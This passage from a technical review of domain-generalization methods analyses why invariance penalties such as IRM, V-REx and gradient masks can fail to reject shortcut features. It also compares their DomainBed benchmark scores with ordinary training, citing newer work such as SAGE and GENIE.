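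Shortcuts can also outperform the invariant features on their own. In the researchers' simulations with unit variances, a predictor based only on z_e had a lower error than the best invariant predictor until the number of environments reached roughly d_e − d_c, or about 90 environments for 100 environment-dependent and 10 invariant features. The researchers expect complex data such as images to have far more environment-dependent features than training environments, although these features can't easily be counted.

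Comparing losses instead of optima does not avoid the problem. V-REx penalises the variance of the loss across environments. If the variances σ_e² are equal, the shared shortcut has the same loss in every environment, so this penalty is zero too.

### A predictor that changes outside the training data

More environments help in the linear case because each one further constrains the model. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for nonlinear models. They construct a representation that passes on only the invariant features when z_e is close to a training mean or its negative, and all the features everywhere else. The classifier uses the ERM weights for the features it receives.

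In high dimensions, this arrangement is almost undetectable in training. Most points drawn from a Gaussian with 200 features, each with unit variance, lie about √200, or 14, from its mean. If "close" means within a distance of 20, the paper's bound implies that at most about one training example in 70 billion falls outside the region. The predictor therefore matches the best invariant predictor on practically all the training data, and its IRM penalty is tiny.

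A new environment can still lie almost entirely outside the region. Suppose there are ten training environments, and the new mean is at least 25 away from each training mean and its mirror image. Fewer than one test example in 100,000 would enter any of the 20 balls, because it would have to land at least five standard deviations from its own mean. The model then behaves like ERM on nearly every example. If the shortcuts have reversed strongly enough, the model is wrong more than 97 per cent of the time.

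Deutsch's astronomer, who kept the axis-tilt theory for the known world and replaced it elsewhere, made the same kind of change. No score computed on data from the known world can reliably detect such a change, so the result applies to far more than IRM. The researchers extend it to V-REx and similar objectives. The theorem proves that a bad solution with a nearly perfect score exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn to recognise the training region and switch rules at its edge, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that from ordinary training.

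Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments, ERM or training for the worst case should do just as well as IRM. But environments can cover all the inputs without covering all the correlations. Both Coloured MNIST training environments contain every combination of digit and colour, yet ERM fails when the correlation between colour and label reverses. IRM could help there, because the environments share the same kinds of inputs but differ in how well colour predicts the label.

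### When a larger penalty increases reliance on colour

The practical version of IRM has another weakness, which adding more environments of the same kind would not fix. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella, Sutherland and Srebro reduce Coloured MNIST to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ represents the digit and differs from Y with probability α in every environment. X₂ represents the colour and differs from Y with probability β_e in environment e.

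With the original Coloured MNIST values (α = 0.25, and β_e = 0.1 and 0.2), both full IRM and the version behind IRMv1 find the rule that uses only the digit. Kamath and colleagues then made the digit more reliable, with α = 0.1 and β_e = 0.2 and 0.25. The table gives the results for a loss of half the squared error, with a test environment where β is 0.9:

| | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss |
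|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ grows without limit | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

As λ increases, the optimal IRMv1 predictor moves smoothly from the first row to the last, so a stronger penalty makes it rely more on colour. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a short derivation. For a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, the penalty is zero in an environment if

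w₁² + w₂² + 2a·b_e·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b_e·w₂

where a = 1 − 2α and b_e = 1 − 2β_e. For this to hold at two different values of b_e, the terms with and without b_e must balance separately:

2a·w₁w₂ = w₂

w₁² + w₂² = a·w₁

If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is 0 or a, and these are the two solutions that full IRM also accepts. If w₂ is not zero, then w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂² = ½ − 1/(4a²). This second pair of solutions exists when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Neither condition contains β_e, so these solutions have zero penalty in every environment of this family, and adding more such environments can't rule them out.

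The IRMv1 penalty misses these errors because it tests only whether multiplying all outputs by the same factor would lower the loss. With β = 0.2, the IRMv1 solution outputs 0.956 when digit and colour both point to +1, while the correct average of Y is 0.946. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, it outputs 0.294, while the correct average is 0.385. The first output is too large and the second too small, and their effects on the derivative cancel. Full IRM would reject this solution because it lets the classifier be any function of the representation, and such a classifier could correct the two outputs separately.

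All three predictors in the table make the same yes-or-no decisions, because the digit always has the larger weight, so the failure affects confidence and squared error but not accuracy. The failure was also milder when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a matching version of Coloured MNIST. Across 100 random choices of settings and data splits, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer in a network that processed digit and colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit model.

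Full IRM can also select the wrong one of two invariant predictors. In another of their examples, X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and +1, and in every environment the average of Y given either variable is 0.3 times that variable. The rule based on either variable alone therefore satisfies IRM. But X₂ is zero more often in some environments than in others, and a value of zero gives no information about Y. If X₂ is rarely zero in the training environments, IRM selects the rule based on X₂. In the most extreme new environments, X₂ is almost always zero, so this rule does no better than always predicting zero, while the rule based on X₁ has the same loss as before.

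### True causes that disagree

The opposite mistake is to reject a real mechanism because its strength varies. Suppose a shadow on a lung scan reflects the disease itself but identifies it correctly in 90 per cent of cases with a new scanner and 80 per cent with an old one. If the model has a single weight on the shadow, the gradients are the same as in the colour example. The AND-mask raises the weight to 1.386, IGA's penalty is constant, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero only if the model ignores the shadow. These methods use only match rates and gradients, so they cannot distinguish an unstable shortcut from a true sign of disease whose reliability varies in the same way.

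The same thing happens in regression if the size of an effect changes. Let Y equal X plus noise in one environment and 2X plus noise in another. X causes Y in both, but the best weight is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so IRM accepts only a weight of zero. Changing only the noise would not cause this problem in regression, but in classification noisier labels usually change the average of Y given X too.

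If the constraint is exact, very small differences between environments can leave predicting zero as the only solution. Kamath and colleagues started with three environments in which the digit gave the wrong label 25 per cent of the time. To imitate the effect of finite samples, they changed these error rates to 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 per cent and made similarly small changes for colour. The exact constraint then allowed only the zero predictor. IRMv1 gave nearly the same results as before while λ was moderate, then switched abruptly to the zero predictor as λ grew.

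An error of half a percentage point is normal sampling variation for about 7,500 examples per environment. The best λ therefore depends on the amount of data. It has to be large enough to reject the shortcut but small enough to tolerate random variation in the mechanism. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ could grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but they don't derive one.

### Better environments and stronger assumptions

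Better-chosen environments can solve the problem of the single colour weight. If colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 40 per cent in the other, the gradients at w = 0 would be −0.4 and +0.1. Because the signs differ, a unanimous AND-mask would keep the weight at zero. The IRMv1 penalty would also increase steadily with w, so a model that had already learned colour would not get stuck in a local minimum of the penalty. One environment in which the shortcut reverses therefore helps more than many in which it only varies in strength.

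This works only if the mechanism does not also reverse, and someone has to know which conditions to vary. Collecting data under new lighting may break a shortcut based on brightness but leave intact one based on the photographer's choice of background.

Assumptions about how environments vary can reduce the number of environments needed. Kamath and colleagues consider environments controlled by adjustable parameters, such as the error rate of colour. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, and the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of these parameters, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify all the invariant predictors. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, is determined everywhere by its behaviour on a small interval, so an invariance that holds on one interval of parameter values holds for all of them.

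Continuity alone does not guarantee that a feature that is reliable in the sampled environments is reliable in all of them. In one counterexample, only colour's error rate changes over the first quarter of the parameter's range, and only the digit's changes after that. Even with infinitely many environments from that first quarter, the digit would wrongly appear reliable everywhere.

The theorem is consistent with the larger number of environments required by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who study continuous features. For continuous inputs, and for the scalar version of IRM behind IRMv1, the proof by Kamath and colleagues needs infinitely many training environments. The two-environment result also assumes exact knowledge of each distribution, so it doesn't establish how different the environments must be in practice.

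A stricter definition of invariance would help with some of the counterexamples. Requiring the label and the representation to have the same joint distribution in every environment would make IRM choose X₁ in the example with two invariant predictors. But no representation can meet this requirement if the proportion of positive labels differs between environments, as with hospitals that have different rates of pneumonia.

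### Partial invariance

Looser definitions address the opposite problem, where a cause is rejected. Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting a classifier if its loss in every environment is within some ε of the lowest loss achievable there with the same representation. Their three slightly altered environments show how this could work. The best weight for the digit alone is 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so a shared weight of 0.5 adds at most 0.00005 to the loss in any environment. The best weight for colour alone ranges from 0.396 to 0.79, and any shared weight adds at least 0.019 to the loss in some environment. Any ε between 0.00005 and 0.019 therefore keeps the digit and rejects colour.

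The method depends on the mechanism varying less than the shortcuts do. If the lung shadow and the colour both match the label 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 80 per cent in the other, no value of ε separates them. Implementing such a rule in practice has also been called an open challenge, because it still requires finding the best classifier for every candidate representation.

Lowering the AND-mask's agreement threshold allows another kind of partial invariance. The model can then learn a causal feature that fails under one unusual condition, but it can also learn a shortcut that reverses in only one environment, even though that environment may be the only evidence against the shortcut.

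### How many examples are enough

The theorems about the number of environments mostly assume unlimited data. With finite data, a method must also distinguish real differences between environments from sampling noise. For a single feature, a gap between match rates of 80 and 90 per cent equals two standard errors with about 100 examples per environment. A gap between 80 and 81 per cent needs about 12,500 examples per environment to reach the same threshold. These figures are only a rough lower bound for a neural network, which compares many possible representations at once.

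According to Kamath and colleagues, Ahuja and others (2021) bounded the number of examples needed for an approximate form of the scalar constraint. They also argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments' inputs overlap considerably.

A more recent paper, *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), claims that, for any number of environments, the number of examples needed in each is a constant divided by the number of environments, plus a fixed minimum. But the proof relies on a backwards inequality. It assumes that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers, each fitted to its own environment.

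The resulting theorem has a simple counterexample. Suppose the label equals the colour in one environment and the opposite of the colour in the other. Separate classifiers based on colour make no mistakes, while any shared classifier is wrong half the time on average. This gap remains however much data is added, but Zheng's bound on it shrinks to zero as the data grows.

More data from the same environments can make ordinary training more likely to choose the shortcut. Li considers a learner that picks whichever of two rules, shortcut or invariant, makes fewer mistakes on its sample. If the shortcut matches the label 90 per cent of the time in training and the invariant input matches it 77.5 per cent of the time, the learner has at least a 79 per cent chance of picking the shortcut after 200 examples and at least a 99 per cent chance after 600.

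## Tests on real data: DomainBed and after

In natural data, unlike in the designed counterexamples, nobody knows in advance which features are shortcuts, so researchers train a model on some environments and measure its accuracy in another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a software package that tests many methods this way under the same conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that earlier research had no common standard for training and evaluation. Differences between published scores could therefore come from the network or the tuning as easily as from the method.

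### Seven datasets and three ways to choose a model

The first version of DomainBed covers only image classification:

| Dataset | Environments | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 3 relations between colour and label | 2 | 70,000 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 10 | 70,000 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 |
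| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product images, photos | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 locations of wildlife cameras | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from photos to quick drawings | 345 | 586,575 |

Each environment is the test set once while the model trains on the others, and a method's score on a dataset is its average over these tests. For the five datasets without digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet. For the digit datasets, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

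For every method and test environment, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the weight of any penalty. They then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

Someone then has to pick one of the 20 models without knowing how well it will do in the new environment. DomainBed offers three rules:

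- Training-environment validation holds back a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on this held-back data.
- Leave-one-environment-out validation retrains each combination of settings several times, each time without one of the training environments, and picks the combination with the best average accuracy on the missing one.
- Test-environment validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test environment itself.

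Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-environment validation a valid way to compare methods, because a real user would either have no data from the test environment or could train on it. They include it to show what a method could achieve with ideal settings, and they apply it only to the final state of each of the 20 models. They also argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because every rule relies on an assumption about how new environments resemble the old ones.

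### ERM matches the specialised methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected earlier results for four datasets. Their own ERM runs averaged 81.9 per cent accuracy on these, compared with 81.6 for the best published competitor on each dataset. ERM lost only on PACS, with 85.5 per cent against 87.8 for RSC, a method that discards the most active features during training. But when they ran RSC in DomainBed, it reached only 85.2 per cent on PACS, and 86.2 even with settings chosen on the test environment. Part of RSC's published lead must therefore come from something other than the method's basic idea.

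Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then compared ERM with 13 other methods on all seven datasets. With training-environment validation, ERM averaged 66.6 per cent and IRM 65.4. The best method was CORAL, which matches feature covariances, with 67.5. They conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point and that none of the improvements is statistically significant. The one-point limit holds for two of the three selection rules, but with leave-one-environment-out validation CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points, 65.0 to 63.2.

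The scores are similar partly because of how the test is designed. Most of the methods can behave like ERM if their penalty weight is small enough, and the random search includes small weights. A selection rule that favours accuracy in the training environments can then pick a model that hardly uses the method.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points. That average includes two datasets of digits, which used neither network. On the other five datasets, the gain was about five points.

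Small differences between the averages are also unstable. In the 2020 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, IRM averaged 69.2 per cent and ERM 68.9 with test-environment validation. In the 2021 version, IRM averaged 66.9 and ERM 68.7. IRM's score had fallen by eight points on DomainNet and four on OfficeHome.

### Why the selection rule matters on Coloured MNIST

Some earlier papers did not say how they had chosen their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this leaves open the possibility that they used test data, though they do not show that anyone did. Their own results on Coloured MNIST show how much it could matter:

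| Models chosen on | ERM | IRM | IRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training environments | 51.5 | 52.0 | 0.5 |
| A left-out training environment | 36.7 | 40.3 | 3.6 |
| Data from the test environment | 57.8 | 67.7 | 9.9 |

A comparison of IRM with test-chosen settings and ERM without them would have shown a lead of 16 points.

These averages combine very different results from three environments, in which colour matches the label 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time. With training-environment validation, ERM's test accuracies were 71.7, 72.9 and 10.0 per cent. When either of the first two environments is used for testing, the training data include the third, where the colours are reversed. Colour then matches the pooled training labels only 45 or 50 per cent of the time, so ERM learns the digits. Only the test on the third environment requires a method to reject the colour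 shortcut, and IRM scored 10.2 per cent there, almost the same as ERM.

IRM could have found the digits and still scored poorly. When the test environment is the one with reversed colours, a model that follows colour gets about 85 per cent of the held-back training data right, while a perfect digit model gets at most 75 per cent. Training-environment validation therefore rejects the invariant model if a colour model is among the 20. Leaving out one of the two training environments for validation does not help, because colour predicts the label well in both.

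Leave-one-environment-out validation causes another problem when the reversed environment is one of the two training environments. Each retrained model is then trained on only one environment, learns its colour rule, and does far worse than guessing on the other. A model that has learned nothing scores about 50 per cent, so validation selects it. This is probably what happened to ERM, since its average of 36.7 per cent is what two results of 50 per cent and one of 10 would give.

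Validation on data from the test environment can identify a model that relies on digit shape rather than colour. If the scores for the other two environments stayed near 73 per cent, ERM's average of 57.8 per cent implies about 27 per cent on the environment where the colour correlation is reversed, and IRM's average of 67.7 per cent implies about 57 per cent. So IRM reduces the use of colour under some settings, but a user needs information about the new environment to find those settings.

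The random search may also have hurt IRM's performance. It draws the penalty weight between 0.1 and 100,000, with every factor of ten equally likely, so only about three of the 20 draws exceed 10,000. Earlier experiments on Coloured MNIST used a weight of about 91,000.

### How the gradient masks scored

Shahtalebi and colleagues added the AND-mask and the SAND-mask to the comparison in 2021, using the same networks. They omitted leave-one-environment-out validation because of its cost. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

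| Method | Coloured MNIST, chosen on training environments | Coloured MNIST, chosen on test environment | Seven datasets, chosen on training environments | Seven datasets, chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| AND-mask | 51.3 | 58.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| SAND-mask | 51.8 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 69.2 |

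These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since newer pretrained networks do far better on the same photographs. But the scores are still the most direct comparison of the masks with ERM, and both masks scored slightly lower. On Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 5.4 points higher than the SAND-mask with the same selection rule in Shahtalebi and colleagues' own table, which contradicts their claim that the SAND-mask significantly improved the best accuracy.

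The AND-mask's score on Coloured MNIST is what we would expect from the single-weight example, where the mask lowered the model's confidence without changing its decisions.

DomainNet accounts for about half of the AND-mask's gap to ERM on the seven-dataset average and most of the gap for IRM and the SAND-mask. With training-environment validation, ERM scored 40.9 per cent on DomainNet, the AND-mask 37.2, IRM 33.9 and the SAND-mask 32.1. DomainNet has by far the most images and classes, so a method that blocks updates or adds a strong penalty may not have learned enough by the end of training. That would be a different failure from learning the wrong feature, and it would call for longer training or a milder mask.

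### Newer results and larger pretrained networks

Ballas and Diou tested SAGE, their 2026 method, on the five datasets without digits. They started from the image network of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and used training-environment validation. Cho and colleagues used the older ResNet-50 for GENIE, their 2025 optimiser based on the one-step generalization ratio. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

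| Method | Starting network | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with Adam | ResNet-50 | 63.3 |
| SAM | ResNet-50 | 64.1 |
| FAD | ResNet-50 | 65.3 |
| GENIE | ResNet-50 | 66.9 |
| ERM | CLIP | 75.5 |
| IRM | CLIP | 75.6 |
| CORAL | CLIP | 76.0 |
| SAM | CLIP | 76.2 |
| Fish | CLIP | 76.3 |
| Gradient-guided annealing | CLIP | 77.1 |
| BOA | CLIP, with SAM pretraining | 78.1 |
| SAGE | CLIP | 78.9 |

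(Ballas and Diou print an average of 75.0 for Fish, but its five scores average 76.3.) SAM and FAD both look for flat minima.

Changing the starting network raised ERM's average by 12.2 points, while SAGE added 3.4 points to ERM on the same network. ERM's largest increase was on DomainNet, from 40.9 to 59.5 per cent. CLIP's training images may well have included paintings, sketches and clip art, in which case an environment held out in DomainBed was not entirely new to the network. The starting networks also differ in both design and training data, so the comparison cannot show which difference helped.

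Among the methods that started from CLIP, those that compare gradients between environments did slightly better than plain SAM. Fish gained 0.8 points over ERM and gradient-guided annealing gained 1.6, while SAM gained 0.7. The gains are modest, and the baseline scores come from another paper, which may have used different tuning.

SAGE combines both approaches. Besides adding noise when gradients disagree, it looks for flat minima by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, as SAM does. Ballas and Diou removed its components one at a time on OfficeHome:

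| Version | Accuracy on OfficeHome |
|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1 |
| Muon optimiser | 85.5 |
| SAGE without orthogonalised gradients | 86.3 |
| SAGE without scaling by layer | 86.6 |
| SAGE without agreement noise | 86.8 |
| SAGE | 87.1 |

Orthogonalising the gradients and scaling by layer are both parts of the search for flat minima. Without gradient agreement, SAGE was still 2.7 points better than ERM, and the agreement noise added only 0.3. These contributions may not be additive, and the split might differ on a dataset with stronger shortcuts. But on OfficeHome, most of SAGE's advantage comes from something other than agreement between environments, so the result gives only limited support to Ballas and Diou's argument that flatness and alignment are both necessary.

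### A gain without comparing environments

GENIE rescales each parameter's update without using the environment labels. Cho and colleagues nevertheless obtained a larger gain over ERM than SAGE did, at 3.6 points, though with a weaker starting network. (They describe this as an improvement of 5.69 per cent, which is relative to Adam's accuracy.)

They also trained models on a single environment and tested them on the others. On four datasets, GENIE averaged 58.5 per cent, SAM 52.6 and Adam 51.2. GENIE's lead over Adam was 7.3 points, compared with 4.2 on the same datasets with several training environments. With only one training environment, a method can't compare environments, so GENIE's advantage must come from something else.

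Adding such a comparison did not help on average. With several training environments, GENIE alone scored 72.6 per cent on these datasets, while GENIE combined with CORAL scored 71.9. The combination was 0.9 points better on OfficeHome but 3.6 points worse on Terra Incognita.

Cho and colleagues' ablation on PACS attributes most of the gain to the rescaling:

| Components | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
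| None (ERM with Adam) | 84.2 |
| Rescaling | 87.4 |
| Rescaling and noise | 85.0 |
| Rescaling and random masking | 85.1 |
| All three | 88.4 |

Noise and random masking each lowered accuracy by more than two points when added alone, but together they raised it by one. This could be a real interaction, or it could reflect random variation or tuning. The same method scored 87.8 per cent on PACS in the paper's main comparison.

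The single-environment results give a rough estimate of this variation. CORAL's penalty compares pairs of environments, so it should have no effect when there is only one, and adding it to Adam left the scores unchanged. Adding it to GENIE, however, changed the score by up to 2.2 points on a single dataset, presumably because random choices or settings differed between the runs.

Tuning can have much larger effects. In Cho and colleagues' main table, which takes its baseline scores from an earlier paper, SGD reached 68.5 per cent on OfficeHome. In their own timing experiment, it reached only 51.3 per cent after 5,000 steps and 63.9 per cent after 15,000. Comparisons between optimisers are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers have tuned all of them with equal care.

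Alignment methods that match more than gradients have not clearly performed better either. Chen and colleagues compared CMA, which matches both gradients and Hessians, with ERM, CORAL and Fishr on selected DomainBed datasets. They report that CMA matched the best existing performance, although their theory gives reasons to expect it to outperform methods that match only one of the two.

### Do the datasets contain harmful shortcuts?

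The weak results could mean that agreement methods fail to reject natural shortcuts, or that these datasets contain few shortcuts. If models mostly learn features that remain useful in new environments, a model with higher accuracy in the training environments will usually do better in new ones too. ERM would then be hard to beat, and a method that gave up accuracy in the training environments for invariance would tend to do worse.

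Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give some evidence for this. They attribute ERM's strong results partly to the larger network, and suggest that better accuracy on familiar data is a dominant factor behind better accuracy in new environments. They also hypothesise that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new environments depends mainly on their original ImageNet accuracy. But their experiment compared only two sizes of network, and a larger network may also have learned inherently more robust features.

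The way the datasets were built gives a reason to expect such a relation. In the 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes the kind of image but probably gives no information about the correct label. For example, a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". In Coloured MNIST, the relation between the image and the label changes with the environment.

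Their selection results offer a further check. If accuracy in the training environments is a good guide to accuracy in a new one, choosing ERM's settings on test data should improve its score very little:

| Dataset | Chosen on training environments | Chosen on test environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 51.5 | 57.8 | +6.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.6 | +0.1 |
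| PACS | 85.5 | 86.7 | +1.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.4 | −0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 53.0 | +6.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 41.3 | +0.4 |

On five of the seven datasets, choosing among the 20 models with data from the training environments worked nearly as well as choosing with data from the test environment. This fits the view that those five datasets contain few shortcuts whose harm depends on the settings. They could still contain shortcuts, because if all 20 models relied on the same one, even choosing with test data would not find a better model.

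Terra Incognita is the natural dataset where the two guides diverge, and the one where a shortcut is easiest to imagine. Each camera stays in one place, so a model can learn from the background which animals are common there. But with settings chosen on the test environment, ERM scored 53.0 per cent, IRM 50.5, the SAND-mask 50.2 and the AND-mask 49.8. If backgrounds are the problem, the agreement methods did not solve it. Blur, poor light and rare species also make this dataset difficult, so the divergence need not come from a shortcut.

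GENIE and SAGE both made their largest gains over ERM on Terra Incognita, 7.6 points for GENIE and 5.0 for SAGE. GENIE's score of 52.0 per cent is still slightly below the score ERM reached on the same kind of network when its settings were chosen using test data. GENIE's advantage on this dataset may therefore come partly from training well without careful tuning.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) divides the possible causes of error more finely, into underfitting the training set, test classes that the model's features cannot separate, a mismatch between training and test features, and a classifier that is not invariant. Agreement between environments is most relevant to the last. For example, if a network trained on photographs has no features that separate sketched dogs from sketched horses, discarding shortcuts will not create them.

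Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether good performance is possible on some of their datasets. They ask why a network trained only on realistic photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and note that labeling a few cartoons would be easier in practice. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving data from different cities as more realistic alternatives. Data from hospitals with different scanners and disease rates would also be closer to the pneumonia example.

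In experiments on text, results in familiar and new environments differ clearly when researchers build the shortcut themselves. In tests by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRMv1 did worse than ERM on familiar environments and better once the shortcuts reversed, so training-environment validation would have favoured ERM every time. Chen and colleagues trained only the final layer on three datasets, including MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They chose these datasets as cases where one classifier can be optimal in every environment, and they measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples. This measure can expose a shortcut that average accuracy hides, because the examples that contradict the shortcut may be a small part of the data.

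## A one-feature model of how each penalty acts on a shortcut

DomainBed searches for a good penalty weight by trying random values across several powers of ten. A small model that can be solved exactly gives a better idea of what happens as the weight rises. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui use each method's formula to predict whether its penalty removes a shortcut at some finite strength, only weakens it, or makes training unstable.

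### A feature with two weights

The model predicts a target Y from one feature X, and its output is βX. The influence β is a product of two weights, β = wθ, as in a network with two layers and one unit in each. Apart from a constant, half the mean squared error in environment e is

−c_e β + ½ q_e β²

where c_e is the average of XY in that environment and q_e is the average of X². Four numbers describe the feature and its training:

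- The task signal a is the average of c_e over the environments and measures how strongly X predicts Y.
- The curvature m is the average of q_e.
- The weight decay μ is the strength of an ordinary penalty, ½μ(w² + θ²), that pulls both weights towards zero.
- The environmental sensitivity γ measures how much the feature's behaviour differs between environments, and is zero for a perfectly stable feature.

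The full objective is

−a·wθ + ½(m + λ₄γ)·w²θ² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)·w² + ½μ·θ²

The model has two idealised penalties. The quadratic penalty, with strength λ₂, acts on w². The quartic penalty, with strength λ₄, acts on β², which is of fourth degree in the weights.

### Where the weights settle

At equilibrium, the derivatives with respect to w and θ are both zero:

(μ + λ₂γ)·w = θ·[a − (m + λ₄γ)β]

μ·θ = w·[a − (m + λ₄γ)β]

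Setting both weights to zero always satisfies these equations. If neither weight is zero, multiplying the equations and dividing by wθ gives

[a − (m + λ₄γ)β]² = μ(μ + λ₂γ)

Multiplying the second equation by w shows that the bracket has the same sign as β, so only one root remains. The stable equilibrium is therefore

|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

The quadratic penalty reduces the numerator, which reaches zero at λ₂ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ. The quartic penalty only increases the denominator, so it shrinks the feature but never removes it.

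The threshold exists because β has two factors. If β were a single weight, the data would pull it away from zero with constant force a, while the pull of a squared penalty would vanish as β approached zero, so the penalty could never bring β all the way to zero. With two factors, the data pull on w with force aθ, which also vanishes as the weights shrink. Whether the feature keeps a nonzero weight then depends on which pull is stronger near zero.

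Without weight decay (μ = 0), the square root is zero and the quadratic penalty has no effect on β, because the network can shrink w and enlarge θ by the same factor. Arjovsky and colleagues had to hold the classifier fixed in IRM to close a similar loophole.

### A shortcut and a stable feature

Suppose a shortcut and a stable feature both have a = 0.5, m = 1 and μ = 0.1, but the shortcut has a sensitivity of 1 and the stable feature 0.05. The formula gives these values of β:

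| Strength | Shortcut, quadratic penalty | Stable feature, quadratic penalty | Shortcut, quartic penalty | Stable feature, quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The quadratic penalty removes the shortcut at a strength of 2.4 and the stable feature at 48, so any strength in between keeps only the stable feature. The best choice is just above 2.4. Under the quartic penalty, the shortcut keeps more than a twentieth of the stable feature's influence, however strong the penalty is.

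These figures are for models with only one feature. Two features that both predict Y are correlated, so each gets a smaller weight in a joint model. If they are independent given Y, both weights are 0.32 without a penalty. A quadratic penalty of 3 removes the shortcut and raises the stable feature's weight to 0.34.

A stable feature can disappear before a shortcut, because the threshold depends on the signal as well as the sensitivity. With μ = 0.1 again, a shortcut with a = 0.8 and γ = 0.2 survives up to a penalty strength of 31.5. A stable feature with a = 0.3 and γ = 0.05 disappears at 16, although it is a quarter as sensitive.

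A shortcut can also become harmless without disappearing completely. With two binary inputs, as in the classifier that Li analyses, a shortcut with a weight of 0.10 would not change any decisions if the stable feature had a weight of 0.35, although several weak shortcuts together could outweigh the stable feature.

### The analogy with magnets

The threshold resembles the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. In Landau's theory, a magnet settles where its free energy is lowest, and near the critical temperature T_c this energy is roughly ½a₀(T − T_c)M² + ¼bM⁴, where M is the magnetisation and a₀ and b are positive constants. Above T_c the minimum is at M = 0, and below T_c there are two minima, at opposite values of M. If θ takes its best value for each w, the objective has the same form near w = 0, with w in place of M and λ₂ in place of T. The two minima then describe the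 same predictor, because reversing the signs of both weights leaves β unchanged. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) reported a transition of this kind for ordinary weight decay. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that linear networks with one hidden layer acquire features one after another as weight decay falls. In both works, deeper networks change abruptly instead of gradually, so the smooth decline to zero depends on β having exactly two factors.

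### Why a variance penalty works here

IGA's penalty on the variance of the gradients had no effect on a single colour weight, because the two environments' gradients differed by a constant. Here the gradients in environment e are

for w: θ·(q_e β − c_e)

for θ: w·(q_e β − c_e)

Each gradient carries the other weight as a factor, so shrinking the weights also shrinks the disagreement. If q_e is the same in every environment, the variance is

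V_c · (w² + θ²)

where V_c is the variance of c_e. This is extra weight decay on both weights, in proportion to how much the signal varies. With a penalty weight λ, the equilibrium becomes

|β| = max(0, |a| − μ − 2λV_c) / m

For example, if c_e is 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, with m = 1 and μ = 0.1, then V_c is 0.01 and IGA removes the feature at λ = 20. Unlike the idealised quadratic penalty, IGA would work even without weight decay, because it acts on both factors.

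An AND-mask gains nothing from the additional factor, which is the same in every environment and so does not change whether the signs agree.

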